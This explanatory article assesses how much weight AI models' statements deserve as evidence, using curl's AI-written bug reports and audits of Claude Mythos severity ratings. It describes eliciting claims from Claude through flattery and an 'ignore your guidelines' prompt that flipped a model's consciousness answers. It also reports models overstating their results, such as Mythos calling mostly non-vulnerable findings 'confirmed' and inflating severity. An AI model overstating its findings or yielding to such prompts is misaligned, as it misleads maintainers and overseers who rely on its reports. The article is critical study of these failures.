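# AI Models' Own Statements as Evidence About Vulnerabilities and Safety

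## What a model's statement can be evidence of

A model statement is a claim in text generated by an AI language model, for example that a program contains a security flaw or that the model deleted a file by mistake. People cite these statements as evidence in bug reports, news stories and AI safety research. How much weight a statement deserves depends on its subject, how it was produced, and how often the model would produce the same statement if it were false.

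Suppose a researcher persuades a company's chatbot to describe a hidden function that exposes other customers' files. The researcher asks how serious this is, and the chatbot replies, "This is a critical vulnerability in my architecture." The researcher then sends the company a report quoting that reply. Severity ratings grade how much harm a software flaw could do, as low, medium, high or critical. The chatbot produced both the description of the flaw and its rating, and nobody has yet seen a customer's file.

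Published work sometimes comes close to this. In SpecterOps' *Emergent Architectural Leakage in Frontier Models* (2026), Max Andreacchi, a consultant at the security firm, describes asking Anthropic's chatbot Claude how it was built and presents the answers as a possible disclosure of its design. Andreacchi checked more than the invented researcher did, by repeating the questions in separate conversations and having Claude run code. Many people who send in reports check less. In Chromium's *Shepherding AI Reports*, Chrome's security team warns its members that AI-generated vulnerability reports are increasing and are "often nonsense".

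### Four subjects of a model's statements

Some statements are about facts outside the model that it can inspect, such as a program's code. The model can read the code if a user pastes it into the conversation or a tool lets the model open the files. It can still misread the code, but a human reviewer can check the statement independently by opening the same files and running the same test.

Statements about the model's past actions are harder to check. They are a form of self-report, which is any statement a model makes about its own behaviour, reasons, abilities or inner workings. During a conversation, a language model's input normally includes the earlier messages and the output of any tools it used, so it can refer to them. After the conversation ends, the model has no record of it unless the developer has stored the text and includes it in a later input. Any account the model gives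 of an action not recorded in its input is a reconstruction based on what usually happens in such cases.

A model's account can be wrong even when it has the relevant text available. Andreacchi had one instance of Claude exchange messages with another, and the first instance concluded that it could only send messages, although it had been receiving replies all along. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a 2025 study in which researchers asked several chatbots to identify 20 hand-drawn sketches and then estimate their scores. Google's Gemini averaged fewer than one correct answer but estimated its score at 14.4. Developers have since replaced the versions used in that study.

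A model may also describe its dispositions and inner workings, such as what it would do in some situation, what its settings are, or why it chose one word over another. It does not read its own weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, but it can copy out the operator's instructions because they are text in its input. A reader who sees only the chat cannot tell a copy from an invention. A vulnerability notice by Cullen (2025) for the CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek responded to a report that its model had revealed "internal parameters" and a "system prompt". DeepSeek judged these to be hallucinations, meaning fluent output that is false or has no source. The company could compare the output with its real settings, but it also had an interest in the answer.

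Some self-reports are easier to test than others. *The Inconsistency Critique* (Petruzella, 2026) separates reports of operational limits ("I don't have access to real-time information") from reports of preferences, feelings and conscious experience. A user can test that stated limit by asking about this morning's news, and a stated preference by watching what the model does. There is no agreed test for a claim of conscious experience. To find out whether models have any real knowledge of their own dispositions, researchers have begun asking them to predict their own behaviour.

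The last subject is the conduct of the model's maker, such as whether the company trained the model on a certain book or knew about a fault before release. The model's information about this comes from what the public had written by the time its training ended, plus anything a user or a web search provides. It normally has no access to the company's meetings or internal files, so its accusations against the company are not an insider's disclosures, though they can look like them.

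### How a chatbot produces an answer

Developers build a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, they train a neural network on an enormous body of text to predict the next token, a word-sized piece of text. The resulting model continues whatever text it receives. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) points out that it may follow a question with another question, because questions often follow questions in the training text. The developers then train the model on example dialogues in which an assistant answers well. After that, they train it on human approval. People pick the better of two candidate answers, and the developers adjust the model towards the kind of answer people pick.

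A model's input contains the user's question, the conversation so far and the operator's system instructions, which the user usually cannot see. From this input, the model computes how likely each possible next token is. The software picks one of the likely tokens at random, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so the same question can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how far the choice may depart from the most likely token. *A Practice Auditing Framework for Large Language Model Use* (2026) also lists platform rules and supplied documents as influences, and concludes that an output is "not what the AI believes".

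*AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, an opinion article in Scientific American, argues that nothing in this process checks whether the text is true, which is too strong a claim for recent systems. Some developers add a stage of training that rewards answers a program has verified as correct, and many chatbots can now search the web or run code before they answer. The claim is more accurate for self-reports. A person comparing two answers to "Why did you do that?" can judge which one reads better but, as Šekrst observes, has no access to the state either answer describes.

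Šekrst traced the origin of the phrase "as an AI language model" using OLMo 2, whose developers publish its training stages and much of its training text. The phrase occurs about 0.28 times per billion tokens in a corpus that approximates OLMo's pretraining text, and about 2,664 times per billion in the example dialogues used to train it. It does not occur in an older corpus of 383 billion tokens, assembled before chatbot transcripts were common. When the finished model opens a denial of consciousness with that phrase, the words are good evidence about what its developers put in the example dialogues but poor evidence about whether it is conscious. A trained claim to be conscious would be equally poor evidence. A statement can therefore be evidence of what a model's developers did even when the model has no knowledge to report.

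Three habits of language models bear on nearly every case in which someone quotes one as evidence.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give answers that match what the user appears to want or believe. Training on human approval encourages it, because people often prefer answers that agree with them. Andreacchi deliberately used flattery and sympathy to get Claude talking about its architecture. These tactics produced a great deal of text, but they also encouraged Claude to produce it whether or not it was accurate.

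Role-play is a model's production of text that fits a character or scene set by the prompt. When Šekrst asked OLMo 2 to write a diary entry as itself, 24 of 25 entries described a human day, with details such as walks by a river and morning birdsong. Nobody would take these for reports. Šekrst compares the model to an actress who says yes when asked during *Hamlet* whether she is Danish. The actress would answer differently offstage, but Šekrst argues that a language model has no offstage life. The ordinary assistant voice also depends on a cue, which counts against treating it as the model's offstage voice. When Šekrst removed the formatting that marks the speaker as an assistant, the share of answers in which OLMo 2 referred to itself as an AI fell from 33.8% to 5.2%.

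Prompt sensitivity is a change in a model's answer caused by wording or context rather than by the facts in question. Asked "Are you conscious?", OLMo 2 denied it in 23 of 25 samples. When the same model was asked for one word and no hedging, it denied being conscious in 15 samples and claimed to be conscious in nine. When it was told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25. The model is small, with about a billion parameters, and these counts do not carry over to the largest systems.

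The effect extends beyond questions about the model itself. In *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*, Jacomy and Borra (2024) asked models for the birth dates of 128 people, using 32 nearly identical wordings of each question and as little random variation as the software allowed. GPT-4, the best model in the 2023 test, was right 54.4% of the time overall and 90.8% of the time when all 32 wordings produced the same date. Falcon-7B, a weaker model, gave the same date under every wording for 20 people but was right about only one of them. Consistency is a good sign that an answer is correct if the model tends to know the subject, but is almost worthless otherwise.

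### Witnesses, instruments and records

Philosophers study statements as evidence under the term testimony, which Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, defines as "any act of telling from one person to another". Trust in a human witness depends on sincerity (meaning to tell the truth) and competence (being in a position to know it). Trust in an instrument depends on calibration, which is how closely its readings, ratings or stated probabilities match what checking finds. Petruzella, drawing on the philosophers Edward Craig and Miranda Fricker, gives the example of a thermometer, which people judge by its calibration and not by its honesty.

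Šekrst sets out two conditions that a self-report must meet to count as testimony about a model's inner state. The word "I" must refer to the system producing the sentence, and the state must have helped produce it. An old recording of someone saying that it is raining fails the second condition as evidence about today's weather. The speaker may have been sincere and correct, but today's weather had no part in producing the words. The test is whether the words would have been different if the state had been different and the prompt the same. Šekrst grants that humans also learn how to talk about feelings, but for humans there is independent evidence that the talk depends on the feelings. Šekrst found no such evidence for the models in the study, which leaves open whether some state contributes to their self-reports.

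Other philosophers also stop short of calling chatbots witnesses. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) argues that a model trained on text inherits what people have told each other but does not become a speaker who takes responsibility for what it says. Löschke, in *Credible LLMs*, proposes assessing language models for credibility rather than trustworthiness.

Petruzella objects that people are inconsistent in treating chatbots as speakers. They argue with chatbots, accept their corrections and cite their answers, but stop treating them as speakers when the subject is the model's inner states, where taking the output seriously could create moral obligations. The objection is strong against someone who trusts a chatbot on history because it sounds well informed but dismisses what it says about itself because it is a machine. It is much weaker against someone who treats every output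 as an instrument reading and checks how accurate past readings have been on each subject. Petruzella accepts that such a policy would be consistent. A bad record on one subject is also a reason for doubt that doesn't depend on prejudice against machines.

In *Taking It Not at Face Value*, Iizuka (2024) focuses on how people interpret a machine's output rather than on the machine itself. Someone who sees a clock showing 1:55:06 usually concludes that it is about 1:55, an interpretation that already allows for error. People can interpret a chatbot's replies in the same way. In the invented security report, the company would be doing this if it treated the reply as a hint about where to look and then checked whether the function existed.

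The company would look for a record, meaning a trace made by the surrounding system rather than by the model's choice of words, such as a server log or a list of executed commands. Statements and records often appear together in one chat window. When Claude ran code for Andreacchi, the error messages returned by the programming environment were records, while Claude's explanation of what they implied about Anthropic's architecture was a statement. A chat transcript is a record that the model produced certain words, but it does not show that the words are true. A model can also produce text that looks exactly like a log, so a reader needs to get the log from the system that wrote it.

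Outsiders often cannot check a model's statement against internal records. *URGENT* (Uzonyi, 2026) describes a ChatGPT answer whose text alone could not show whether it contained another user's data or made-up information. It took an internal review at OpenAI to establish that there had been a technical flaw. Records also have limits, since a list of commands can prove that an agent deleted a database without showing why.

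Some software projects make this distinction in their definition of a flaw. *llm output unpredictability*, a policy page for the chat interface Open WebUI, excludes issues "whose entire impact is the model's output". Under that rule, the quoted word "critical" would not count as evidence of a flaw until someone showed an effect on the system around the model.

### How far a statement should move belief

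If a model is an instrument, its readings can go into the same formula as any other test result. The formula is Bayes' rule, written in odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds express how plausible the claim was before the statement. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the statement if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. If the ratio is 1, the statement is not evidence for or against the claim.

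Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 10% of the flaws people report to a company are real, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. When asked "Is this a real flaw?", a chatbot answers yes for 90% of the real flaws and 80% of the false ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.80, or 1.125, so the posterior odds after a yes are 1.125 to 9, a probability of about 11%. In a batch of 1,000 reports, the chatbot would answer yes to 90 real flaws and 720 false ones. Although it catches most real flaws, its yes is very weak evidence that a flaw is real because it answers yes to false ones almost as often.

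A different chatbot might also answer yes for 90% of the real flaws but for only 5% of the false ones. The likelihood ratio would then be 18, the posterior odds 18 to 9, and the probability about 67%. Out of 1,000 reports, there would be 90 correct alarms and 45 false ones. The two chatbots differ only in how often they raise false alarms, which readers can't tell from a single quoted answer.

Sycophancy makes a model's agreement weaker evidence. A leading question makes a yes more likely whether the claim is true or false, which pushes the likelihood ratio towards 1. If the question is so leading that the model always agrees, the ratio is exactly 1.

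Real ratios can be as poor as the invented 1.125. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) reports how open models judged pairs of program functions, one with a security flaw and one with the flaw repaired. The ratios below are calculated from its figures. The last column is the F1 score, a common measure combining the share of flawed functions a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct.

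| Model | Flawed code it calls vulnerable | Repaired code it calls vulnerable | Likelihood ratio | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct | 99.3% | 99.6% | 1.00 | 0.664 |
| gemma-4-12B-it | 96.0% | 95.3% | 1.01 | 0.659 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 76.4% | 63.7% | 1.20 | 0.636 |
| OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B | 3.4% | 2.5% | 1.36 | 0.064 |

The small Qwen model labels almost everything vulnerable, so its verdict provides no information, even though it has the highest F1 score of the seventeen models with figures here or alongside these. If a function had a 10% chance of being vulnerable, a warning from gpt-oss-20b would raise that to about 12%. OpenHermes has the highest ratio of the seventeen, but it is based on so few warnings that it may be due to chance. This test is harder than telling a vulnerable program from an unrelated non-vulnerable one, because the repaired function in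 each pair closely resembles the vulnerable one.

Asking the model again does not necessarily help. Two yes answers from the better of the invented chatbots would have a combined likelihood ratio of 324 and raise the 10% prior to about 97%, but only if its mistakes were independent. The same model reading the same code is likely to make the same mistake twice. A contributor to a security mailing list on Openwall's site (2026) raised this objection to a proposal to let AI agents filter bug reports, asking how a model could recognise its own hallucinations when it may have written the report itself.

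A user's judgement can add evidence that the model's statement lacks. Iizuka gives an example in which a chatbot's claims are true 60% of the time and the user correctly sorts true from false 90% of the time. About 93% of the claims the user believes are then true. The user's judgement alone raises the odds ninefold, from 1.5 to 1 to 13.5 to 1. Iizuka doubts that people can rely on this skill with chatbots, because they tend to read human qualities into a program that talks, and the cues that show when a person is unsure may be missing.

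For most deployed models, nobody outside the company can work out the ratio. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* makes this complaint about Mythos, an Anthropic model that found serious flaws in widely used software. It says Anthropic published how often security contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings, but not how often the model flagged sound code as flawed.

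## AI-written security reports sent to the curl project

The open-source project curl provides part of that missing count. Its maintainers check every security report they accept for review. Under curl's published disclosure policy, they then make each report public, including those they reject.

curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg founded the project almost thirty years ago and still leads it. Stenberg (2026), in *The pressure*, puts the number of installations, in phones, cars, televisions and servers among other things, at about thirty billion. A small security team handles triage, the first review of a report, which decides whether the problem is real and how urgent it is. When the team confirms a vulnerability, it fixes the code and publishes a CVE, an entry with a public identifier in the shared catalogue of known software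 flaws.

From April 2019 to January 2026 the project also had a bug bounty, which offered money to outsiders who reported security flaws. HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes, hosted it. Researchers earned more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. In the earlier years somewhat more than 15% of submissions described a real vulnerability, so most reports were mistaken even before chatbots came into use.

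### Bugs that did not exist

Stenberg says the quality of reports began to fall in the second half of 2024 and fell much faster in 2025. He explained why in a talk at FOSDEM, a large open-source conference, which Brockmeier (2026) covers in *Open source security in spite of AI*. Finding a flaw and writing it up used to take a lot of work, which discouraged people with nothing to report. Now anyone can ask a chatbot for a security problem in curl, ask it to make the problem sound horrible, and send the answer to the project. If the security team asks a question, the reporter passes it to the chatbot and sends back an apology with a new explanation.

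One report from May 2025 claimed a "novel exploit" in how curl handles HTTP/3, a recent version of the web's transfer protocol. It included demonstration code and output from a debugger, a tool that shows what a program is doing when it fails. The function it named does not exist in curl. According to the slides for Stenberg's talk *Open Source Security in spite of AI* (2026), the crash does not happen either, and someone or something had made up the whole debugger session. The report still looked credible enough that Stenberg spent far too much time on it.

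Stenberg announced two new rules on 6 May 2025, in a post that the software developer Willison (2025) reproduced. Reporters had to say whether they had used AI to find the problem or write the text, and those who said yes could expect questions to test whether they understood their report. The project would also instantly ban anyone who sent "AI slop", the maintainers' term for worthless generated text. Stenberg added that the project had not yet seen a valid report made with AI help. Neither rule worked for long, because people stopped admitting to AI use after three or four reports and a banned reporter could open a new account the next day.

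At FOSDEM, Stenberg estimated that valid reports had fallen from one in six to one in 20 or 30. He gave a similar drop in the post ending the bounty, from above 15% to below 5%. In his slides, he put slop at 30–70% of submissions and said the exact rate was hard to assess. The range is wide because maintainers mostly recognise slop by its style, such as excessive politeness and too many bullet points. The share of valid reports is more reliable because it depends only on how the team closed each case.

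Stenberg blamed money for the exaggerated severity ratings. The bounty paid $500 for a low-severity flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one, and he said "that's why every report is labeled critical". If every report really was labeled critical, the label has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence of a flaw's severity. The label was also very unlikely to be right, since the team had rated nothing above medium since October 2023. The label doesn't show how a chatbot would have rated the same bug if asked neutrally, because the reporter wanted a high rating and may have requested one.

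The bounty cannot fully explain the increase in reports to curl. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, and found that their report volume had stayed flat or fallen slightly while curl's rose sharply. A member of the FOSDEM audience described a 600% increase at a project that had never offered a bounty.

AI tools were also finding real flaws during the same months. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*, a weekly email, counted two obvious pieces of slop among six new reports, but people had used AI-powered tools to find all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication. By February 2026 the project had fixed more than 100 bugs found with such tools. Stenberg attributed the difference to skilled people with good tools checking the output, which the people sending slop did not do.

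### From invented bugs to overstated ones

The project ended its bounty on 31 January 2026 and stopped paying for reports. It moved its reporting to GitHub, which hosts its code, then went back to HackerOne on 1 March without restoring the rewards. It went back partly because GitHub gave the team no way to publish rejected reports and mark them as invalid.

The reports improved from March 2026 onwards, and in April Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos*, "The slop situation is not a problem anymore." Reports were coming in at about double the 2025 rate, and 15–16% of them described real vulnerabilities, a share that matched or slightly exceeded the one before AI. The share in 2025 was below 5%, which implies that the project was now receiving reports of at least six times as many real vulnerabilities per month. Nearly every report now showed signs of AI use in its wording and level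 of detail. Those signs had been good grounds for suspicion a year earlier, but they were now too common to help the team tell true reports from false ones.

There is only weak evidence that ending the bounty caused the change. On 4 February Stenberg wrote that closing it "may not make much difference". The number of reports then dropped substantially while the project was using GitHub, and rose to new heights after it returned to HackerOne. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, git and Python, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend. Better tools could have caused the trend in those projects, but changes to curl's rules could not.

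The Linux kernel's security list offers a closer comparison. Willison (2026) quotes a March 2026 comment on the news site LWN by Willy Tarreau, a developer who helps handle the list's reports. Tarreau wrote that the list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier, then about ten a week over the following year, and that the increase was entirely AI slop. Since the start of 2026, it had received five to ten a day. Most of these were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers. Duplicate reports from different people had also begun to arrive daily.

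Tarreau also hoped that people were now reporting bugs faster than programmers wrote them, in which case the kernel could be "purging a long backlog" (quoted by rgmoore, 2026, in *Significant raise of reports*).

A report could be correct and still be sent to the wrong place. In May, Tarreau (2026) proposed new guidance in *Documentation* for people reporting Linux kernel bugs, because automated tools were increasing the number of security reports even though most of the problems were ordinary bugs. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* (2026) quotes the resulting text, which attributes the misdirected reports to "a lack of awareness of the Linux kernel's threat model". A threat model specifies which attackers a program must withstand and what they are assumed to control already.

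Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, counted seven reports to curl in a week, of which the team confirmed one. The reports were of high quality, but they still tended to describe what Stenberg called "just bugs", and in several recent cases the problem was unclear documentation.

### Why a real bug may not be a vulnerability

A bug is any wrong behavior in a program. It becomes a vulnerability when an attacker can use it to do harm that the program's makers undertake to prevent. curl's policy lists many kinds of bug that usually aren't vulnerabilities. If a hostile server can crash curl but do nothing worse, the team probably won't treat that as a security problem, because a hostile server can already disrupt a transfer by stalling. Small memory leaks don't count either. A bug that appears only when another program uses curl in a way that curl's documentation warns against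 usually doesn't count. The policy also excludes attacks that depend on tricking someone into typing a curl command, since the attacker could have tricked that person into typing something much worse.

A reviewer can therefore describe a piece of code accurately and still be wrong to call it a vulnerability, because whether it is one depends partly on the documentation and on what attackers can do by other means.

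The curl project also judges how severe a flaw is, using four levels. A low-severity flaw is hard or unlikely to exploit, perhaps because it needs a rare combination of settings. A medium-severity flaw is easier to exploit but usually becomes serious only if something else goes wrong. A high-severity flaw is serious on its own and not hard to exploit. A critical flaw lets a remote attacker easily take over a system in a common configuration, without a password or any action by the user.

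People who know the code well also find these distinctions hard to make. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*, recounts that one Friday in April he confirmed a vulnerability, then withdrew the confirmation after deciding that "this is just a bug". The team's verdicts are the best standard available for judging AI-written reports about curl, but some of those verdicts could have gone the other way.

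### Five "confirmed" vulnerabilities

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding security flaws for general release. The company offered open-source projects access through the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports them. Stenberg accepted, but his access was delayed, and someone who already had access scanned curl for the project.

*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the scan, dated 6 May, covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "Confirmed security vulnerabilities". Stenberg found the word "confirmed" "a little amusing when the AI says it confidently by itself". After some hours of work, the security team accepted one of the five as a low-severity flaw. Three were false positives because they concerned shortcomings that curl's documentation already described, and the other was an ordinary bug.

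Stenberg later posted the full text on GitHub, where his username is bagder, as *mythos scan of curl 2026-05-06* (bagder, 2026). It explains what "confirmed" meant. Each finding had to pass five tests, under a heading that promised "no false positives":

- The dangerous value had to come from a network, a file or a user.
- No earlier check in the program could block it.
- The type of data involved could not make the problem impossible.
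- A normal build of curl had to be able to reach the faulty code.
- The finding had to state a concrete consequence.

Several instances of the model read files in parallel, and the main session then reread the source code for every candidate finding. This sensible procedure probably removed many mistakes, but the same model proposed and confirmed the findings, so a misunderstanding in the first reading could survive the second. The five tests do not include checking whether curl's documentation already warns about the behaviour, and three of the findings failed because it does.

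For two of the five, the model also ran code. In one test, a program used curl to request two connections to a file server, one with Alice's key and one with Bob's. The server had authorised only Alice, but curl reused her open connection for Bob's transfer, which succeeded. The model rated this flaw medium and recommended disclosing it first. The curl team did not accept it as a vulnerability. Anyone can repeat such a test, which makes it much better evidence than a second reading, but it shows only how curl behaves, not whether that behaviour breaks a promise made to the developers who use it.

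The finding that the team accepted came from reading the code alone. Some connections start without encryption and switch to it partway through. curl could reuse one of these for a second transfer that required stricter security settings, without comparing the settings first. The model rated the flaw "Low/Medium". CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2026/VULN678* (2026), a bulletin from a French security team, reprints curl's advisory. The advisory lists the flaw as CVE-2026-8286 with low severity and credits Andrew Nesbitt "(powered by Mythos)".

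The rest of the Mythos report, which described about twenty more bugs, was more accurate than its headline list. Stenberg found these bugs very well explained, with "barely any false positives". Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] July 3, 2026*, counted 35 findings in total and reported that the project had addressed all of them in one way or another.

Some of these entries show the model applying curl's policy correctly. It found that a settings file with 150,000 lines of form data would crash the program, and reproduced the crash. It then classed the bug as outside curl's threat model, because an attacker would first have to get the user to run curl with that file. It also put two suspected flaws under a heading for those it was "not confident enough to report". The model's more cautious labels were more reliable than "confirmed". Stenberg did not run the scan and could not share the prompts,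 so it's unclear how much of this caution came from the model rather than its instructions.

Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been "primarily marketing", since he saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools. However, curl was an unusually hard test because other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months, and Stenberg acknowledged that they had found the easier bugs. One heavily searched program is also a poor basis for judging the model's severity ratings elsewhere. Anthropic had outside experts check those ratings on a larger sample. Stenberg still called AI analysers in general significantly better at finding security flaws than any traditional code analyser, and he warned projects against doing without them.

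### A high-severity flaw and a batch of 45 findings

The number of real vulnerabilities continued to grow. The June release fixed eighteen, which Stenberg (2026) called a record for a single release. For each one, the maintainers had to check the claim, write a fix, work out when the mistake entered the code and draft a public advisory. True reports therefore created more work than false ones, and the maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July so they could rest.

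Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the curl team had moved a release forward to 14 October because of one report. The team rated the reported flaw, CVE-2026-92392, as high severity, a rating it had given only twice since 2021. Stenberg wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the flaw was found by OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service that searches important open-source code for security problems and sends the results to maintainers. The project received the report on 15 September, several weeks before it enrolled in the service.

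On 26 October the project began handling low- and medium-severity problems in public. It now asks reporters to post these in the ordinary bug tracker and to use the private channel only for high- and critical-severity problems, or when in doubt. Because there is no longer a bounty, reporters earn nothing by inflating a severity rating, though an inflated rating can still take up the security team's time.

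On 5 November, curl received its first message from OSS-Scanner as a member. The team reviewed a batch of 45 findings, and the table compares its verdicts with those on the five "confirmed" findings from May.

| Verdict of curl's team | Mythos report, May 2026 | OSS-Scanner batch, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 1 | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 | 3 |
| Wrong | 0 | 1 |
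| Total | 5 | 45 |

The one OSS-Scanner finding rated medium ended up as low. The two columns don't compare the tools fairly, because the Mythos report had already moved most of its ordinary bugs to a separate list, and the five findings are too few to support a percentage.

The accuracy of the November batch depends on the claim being tested. Of the 45 findings, 41 (91%) correctly identified something in the code that needed fixing, but only five (11%) were security vulnerabilities. Describing all 45 as vulnerabilities would overstate the number ninefold. It would be just as misleading to say that the scanner had invented the other 40, because 36 of them were real bugs. The HTTP/3 report of May 2025, by contrast, described a function that did not exist.

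Warnings that are right only 11% of the time can still be strong evidence, because vulnerabilities are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one in every 1,000 places the scanner could flag in curl's code contains an unknown vulnerability. The prior odds are then 1 to 999. After a warning with the batch's success rate, the odds are 5 to 40, or 1 to 8, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 125. Such a warning is well worth a maintainer's time, even though it will usually concern something less serious than a vulnerability.

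In April Stenberg expected the project to publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026, but by autumn it had confirmed 81. Aisle, a company that uses AI to search code for flaws, accounts for 35 of curl's CVEs. By autumn Stenberg regarded every recent report as AI-assisted, so the team could no longer save time by setting such reports aside.

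## Expert checks of one model's severity ratings

The curl team accepted one of the five vulnerabilities that Mythos had labeled confirmed, but five findings in one program are weak evidence about the model's ratings in general. Anthropic has used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and it hired outside security firms to check part of the results. The firms judged whether each flaw was real and how severe it was, so readers can compare their verdicts with the model's.

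### How severity scores work

The most widely used scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. An assessor answers eight questions about a flaw, and a fixed formula turns the answers into a base score. Four of the questions cover how hard the attack is: where the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, what privileges the attacker needs beforehand, and whether a victim has to do something. Three cover the harm to confidentiality (exposed data), integrity (altered data) and availability (whether the system keeps working). The last, called scope, is whether the attack crosses into a part of the system that a different authority controls.

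Each answer has a numerical weight. Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025), in *From Description to Score*, give the formula for the difficulty part:

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

For a simple attack over a network that needs no login and no help from a victim, this is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.89. If the attacker must already be an administrator, the weight for privileges falls from 0.85 to 0.27, which reduces the result to about 1.23. With the greatest possible harm and no change of scope, this one change lowers the full base score from 9.8 to 7.2 and the rating from critical to high. Scores of 9.0 or more are critical, 7.0 to 8.9 high, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, and 0.1 to 3.9 low.

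The source code may not show how severe a flaw is. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes a flaw in Temporal Server, a program that coordinates long-running tasks. Mythos rated it critical because an attacker could control tasks in other parts of the server. Temporal's maintainers gave it a low score of 2.3 because the attacker would first need to control an area holding a privileged internal credential, and could then reach only tasks they already knew about. Mythos also rated a flaw in the storage program MinIO critical. An outside firm rated it high, and MinIO settled on medium because the attack requires the credentials of the most powerful account and only lets the attacker read data.

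CVSS also has environmental questions for adjusting a score to one organisation's systems. *Answer Is Cheap, Show Me the Evidence!* (2026) notes that public databases publish only the base score, without these adjustments. Even a base score depends on assumptions about how people normally install and use the program.

### The 198 reports of April 2026

Anthropic researchers published the first comparison of Mythos's severity ratings with those of human reviewers on 7 April, the day the company announced the model. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that expert contractors agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 manually reviewed reports and came within one level of it in 98%. They wrote that if these results held for the remaining findings, Anthropic would have over a thousand more critical-severity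 vulnerabilities and thousands more high-severity ones.

The 198 reports were not a random sample. Claude first ranked the files in each project by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs, and copies of Mythos searched the most promising files first. Another copy then had to confirm that each reported bug was "real and interesting", a step meant to remove minor problems. Anthropic sent the contractors the highest-severity bugs that remained.

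The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that the claim of thousands of severe flaws rested on just 198 reviews. The number of reviews is a minor weakness, because an 89% result from a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of only about four percentage points. How the findings were selected for review matters more, because agreement on the model's best candidates is a poor guide to its accuracy on findings further down the list. The model's rating may also have influenced the contractors if they saw it before choosing their own.

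### The 1,752 findings of May 2026

Six weeks later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported a much larger check. Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for giving selected companies access to Mythos. Anthropic also uses Mythos to scan open-source code itself. Those scans had produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities, 6,202 of which Mythos rated high or critical. Six security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of the 6,202.

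| Reviewers' verdict | Findings | Share of 1,752 |
|---|---|---|
| Not real | 165 | 9.4% |
| Real, but less than high severity | 493 | 28.1% |
| Real, and high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% |

Of the 1,587 real flaws, 69% kept a high or critical rating. Reviewers downgraded three times as many findings as they rejected, so the model was much better at finding flaws than at rating their severity.

Anthropic applied the 62.4% rate to all 6,202 findings and estimated that nearly 3,900 would prove to be high or critical. This estimate is more cautious than the April one because it corrects for the reviewers' downgrades, but it still depends on the unreviewed findings resembling the reviewed ones. Echo, a software supply chain company, thought the reviewed findings were unlikely to be a random sample, according to Help Net Security.

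The fall from 89% to 69% is too large to be due to sampling chance, and it probably understates the difference. The April figure counts only exact matches, whereas the May figure also counts a drop from critical to high as agreement. The change in selection is a likely cause, since the April reports were an early and heavily filtered group. The reviewers may also have applied different standards. Anthropic (2026) explains in a public dashboard of its findings that the outside firms tend to give lower ratings because they consider each project's own severity rules, which Claude does not have when it rates a bug. A wider range of programs and types of flaw could also have made the grading harder. The bugs described in the April post were mostly memory errors, which a standard testing tool can confirm reliably.

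### Flaws the model rated too low

A check of only high and critical ratings can't find severe flaws that the model rated medium or low. In May, 16,817 candidates had those lower ratings. Reviewers had assessed 1,900 findings of all grades. These included 28% of the higher-rated candidates, which leaves only about 150 of the lower-rated ones, or less than 1%. If 5% of the lower-rated candidates were really high or critical, Anthropic's estimate would have missed about 840 severe flaws.

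Some lower-rated bugs may also become serious when combined. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both saw Mythos chain low-severity bugs into high-severity exploits.

By 2 November the dashboard included a comparison, covering all four grades, of Claude's first rating with the outside firm's for 1,868 findings.

| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low |
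|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

Claude's ratings match the firms' exactly in 88.0% of cases and are within one level in 97.9%, almost the same as in April. Rating every finding high would have matched the firms 65% of the time. Where Claude and the firms disagreed, Claude's rating was higher in 169 cases and lower in 56. The firms raised 38 of Claude's 438 medium and low ratings to high or critical, so Claude underrates some severe flaws.

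"Critical" was the least reliable of Claude's labels. The firms kept it for 170 of 302 findings, or 56%, compared with 96% for "high".

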